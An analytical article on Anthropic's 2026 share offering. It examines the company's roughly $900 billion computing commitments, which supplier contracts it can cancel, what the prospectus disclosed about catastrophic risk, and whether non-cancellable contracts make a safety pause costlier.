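The offering raised $81.3 billion, about $79.4 billion of it for Anthropic and the rest for existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Six companies, including Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD, invested another $26 billion privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The four named here also supply Anthropic with computing, so they knew the terms of at least their own contracts.

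The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the draft was also circulating among some investors by late September. Members of the public, for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares, had to rely on press reports until 26 October. They then had 16 days between the first full total and the pricing.

The National Law Review reports that the table of contractual obligations stayed blank through five confidential amendments, but that its headings changed. The first draft had a category for "non-cancelable purchase commitments", which the public filing replaced with operating leases, finance leases and purchase commitments. Those are accounting categories, so they don't show which contracts Anthropic could cancel.

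The blank table probably did investors little harm, because nobody could buy the shares yet and Anthropic had described many of the deals elsewhere in the filing. On the same day, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion of potential spending, about 10 per cent below the later official total. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, this estimate mixes firm and possible spending, so its closeness to the official total may be partly luck.

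### Why the totals differ

In September, Reuters gave amounts for six suppliers in a story carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI and more than $20 billion for AMD. These add up to about $518 billion. The first four total $414 billion, which matches the 80 per cent that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Reuters reported the $518 billion as a minimum, although it seems to include the maximum Anthropic might pay xAI.

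By November the Google, Microsoft and xAI contracts had grown by about $60 billion. Nscale and Lambda, two cloud companies not among the six suppliers, added another $86 billion. Together these account for about $146 billion of the $377 billion increase. The rest presumably comes from other suppliers and longer leases, since the November total runs to 2045.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $320 billion | The obligations table of 2 November, nearly all purchase commitments |
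| $518 billion | Six suppliers, over about ten years |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch's sum of firm and possible spending |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September, through 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | The updated total of 10 November |
| $1.05–1.07 trillion | The $895.4 billion plus possible payments with no fixed amount |

Most of the $575 billion missing from the obligations table is probably in leases for equipment and buildings that suppliers have yet to deliver. Under accounting rules, a company generally doesn't record a lease as a liability until the lease begins.

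Accounts of the possible payments also differ. The National Law Review gives $150 billion to $175 billion. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives $125 billion to $150 billion, for Google chips due between 2028 and 2031. Infobae's range matches the one reported from the October filing, so it may be the older figure.

Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. About half the total, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030, so payments from the end of those 12 months until then average about $116 billion a year. The other half is due between 2031 and 2045.

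### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, from November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom-related leases | About $161 billion | Only after a default |
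| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |

Anthropic can't choose to leave the first four, which total $437 billion. If it uses less than it promised, it must pay Google and Amazon for the shortfall.

The SpaceX contract is much easier to end. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The notice period would cost about $9 billion, less than 8 per cent of the maximum price. That is small enough to leave Anthropic a real choice about whether to continue, unlike the charge of 60 in the swimming-pool example.

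Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the November total depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. The remaining 76 per cent, about $682 billion, has neither. Anthropic could use a termination right whenever it wanted to stop, but a condition might release it only if, say, a supplier failed to get a permit. Investors therefore need a separate figure for termination rights to know how much of the total Anthropic could cancel by choice.

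Anthropic could also default, leaving others with part of the loss. In October several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment, which a new company will lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom will pay the difference between 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

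### Who approved what

Anthropic committed to the contracts before the new shareholders invested. They could decide only whether to buy shares and at what price. If they had all refused, Anthropic would have owed the suppliers the same amount but had about $105 billion less to pay them, including the money from the private sale.

Investors still have real power over the price, because they can offer less if they dislike a commitment. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. There is no evidence that the commitments caused the difference. Investors who had seen the $900.9 billion figure paid more than the top of Anthropic's price range, and the shares opened 34 per cent higher the next day.

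The new shareholders will also have little control over later contracts. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. A shareholder who objects to the next contract can sell, but the company keeps the money it raised from the new shares.

The SEC had no role in approving the spending either. Its staff check disclosure. They can ask a company to explain its accounting, support its claims or describe a risk more fully, but they don't decide whether a ten-year computing contract is wise or an AI model is safe. Norway's parliament, by contrast, sees a reviewed estimate before it sets a project's budget.

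### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe and pausing

Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says that because its models now contribute to its research, AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It describes several of these dangers in terms of their effect on its business.

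The number of pages on risk is a poor measure of candour, because they also cover problems such as losing key staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Companies also rarely state in their risk factors how likely each problem is. A Norwegian road agency has to estimate the probability of hitting bad rock, but Anthropic's investors get a list of possible disasters without the information needed to compare them.

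The warning about training is similarly general. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company as saying that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" and that a run may cost many millions of dollars. This is true, but it gives investors little help in judging a company that spent at least $5.9 billion on research computing and internal use in half a year.

In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up AI research. On the day trading began, Amodei made a broader promise to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, regardless of business pressure.

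The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would delay a particular unsafe model but not slow its work in general. But in February Anthropic dropped its firmer pledge to pause, and investors can't tell from a general promise what would trigger a delay or how long one might last.

Amodei had also argued in September that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That makes a slowdown something like a planned modification, although it depends on other companies. Anthropic could have estimated for investors how a one-year slowdown would affect its revenue and how much it would still owe its suppliers.

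Press accounts of the filing do not describe any insurance that would pay for a catastrophe. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, lists as one of the risks that Anthropic is unsure how to protect itself from liability for harm its models cause.

### The people who bought no shares

Even a perfect prospectus could leave the public exposed, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a planned model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but shareholders bear at most $10 billion of it, since the company can't lose more than it is worth. If the model would otherwise add $40 billion to the company's value, fully informed shareholders should want it built. Everyone else would bear at least $90 billion of the expected harm without having a vote on the decision.

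These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the worst harm could exceed what the company can pay. More disclosure to shareholders wouldn't solve it, and might reassure them that most of the loss would fall on other people.

Securities law exists to protect investors, so a prospectus isn't meant to protect bystanders. That is a job for safety regulation and the courts. Moran reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But this division of responsibility offers bystanders little reassurance, because no other law requires approval before a model is trained or released.

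Bystanders also gained information from the offering, because anyone can read a public filing. Safety regulators receive almost no information about what developers have spent or owe, and the filing gave them some. An official who knows that Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, but not the Google one, can better judge what the company could afford to delay.

### Do the contracts discourage a pause?

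Suppose a training run uses computing that costs K. The finished model would bring the company V, minus an expected loss of H from accidents, lawsuits and damaged trust. If the company pays only for the computing it uses, it should go ahead when V − H is more than K, but if it must pay K anyway and has no other use for the chips, it should go ahead whenever V − H is more than zero.

If V is 150, H is 80 and K is 100, then V − H is 70. A company that could save the 100 by stopping would stop, while one with a non-cancellable contract would continue, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases. The second company would not be committing the sunk-cost error.

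Anthropic has a good answer to this. It can move computing power from training to serving customers and earn a profit, R. With that option, the company should train only if V − H is more than R. In the example, it would pause if it could earn 90 from customers but not if it could earn 50.

In 2026 R was probably high. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and reports that the company earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. A short pause might cost Anthropic very little.

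A long pause would be harder to absorb. Research takes about two thirds of Anthropic's computing, so moving all of it to customers would more than triple the capacity for serving them, and demand might not keep up. Customers might also leave if rivals kept improving their models. Anthropic could try to rent out the chips, but an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that the Google-designed chips Broadcom produces are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer users can work with them. If the danger lay in a model already on sale, as officials claimed with Fable 5, Anthropic couldn't use the spare computing to serve more of that model.

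The contracts also affect how long the company could afford to pause. If two thirds of the $70.7 billion due in the first year is for research, an 11-day halt like OpenAI's would leave about $1.4 billion of computing idle, and a year-long halt would leave $47 billion idle. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sales, enough to pay for either, so Amodei has some basis for saying the offering put it in a stronger position.

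That becomes less true as the yearly payments rise towards $116 billion. If more capable models are also more dangerous, the reasons to pause will get stronger as pausing gets more expensive.

One financing deal adds a direct penalty for lower revenue. Anthropic can pay some of its leases by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent, adding about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Broadcom might also get shares at 85 per cent of the market price. A safety pause that cut revenue could trigger these terms, though paying with notes would also help Anthropic save cash during the pause.

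Voting control doesn't remove this pressure. The founders can ignore shareholders who want a faster release, but they still have to pay the lenders and suppliers.

### Did Anthropic need such long contracts?

Anthropic told investors that future demand for AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it was running short in late 2025. Amodei said at the time that the range of possible demand was so wide that a mistake was hard to avoid, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Buying too little also costs money, as Anthropic's expensive short-term deals in the third quarter showed.

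This is a good reason to reserve computing early, but it doesn't by itself justify giving up the right to cancel for seven to ten years. Suppliers may insist on long terms because they have to finance buildings and chips, but the SpaceX contract shows that at least one large supplier would accept a cancellable contract. Investors could judge this tradeoff better if Anthropic disclosed how much more such a contract costs.

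### What is known about OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI had announced more than $1 trillion in infrastructure obligations by November 2025, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). That looks larger than Anthropic's total, but it comes from announcements rather than a filed account of contracts, and announcements can include money that others will pay. For example, OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

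OpenAI also filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, but Altman later said it would not go public that year. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the main figures as $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, with close to half of the costs paid to Microsoft.

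Those accounts show how much OpenAI depended on one supplier, but the headline figures don't show how much of the $1 trillion is firmly committed or what it would cost to leave. OpenAI's commitments didn't prevent it from briefly pausing training twice in 2026. Without the contract terms, outsiders can't estimate how long a pause it could afford.
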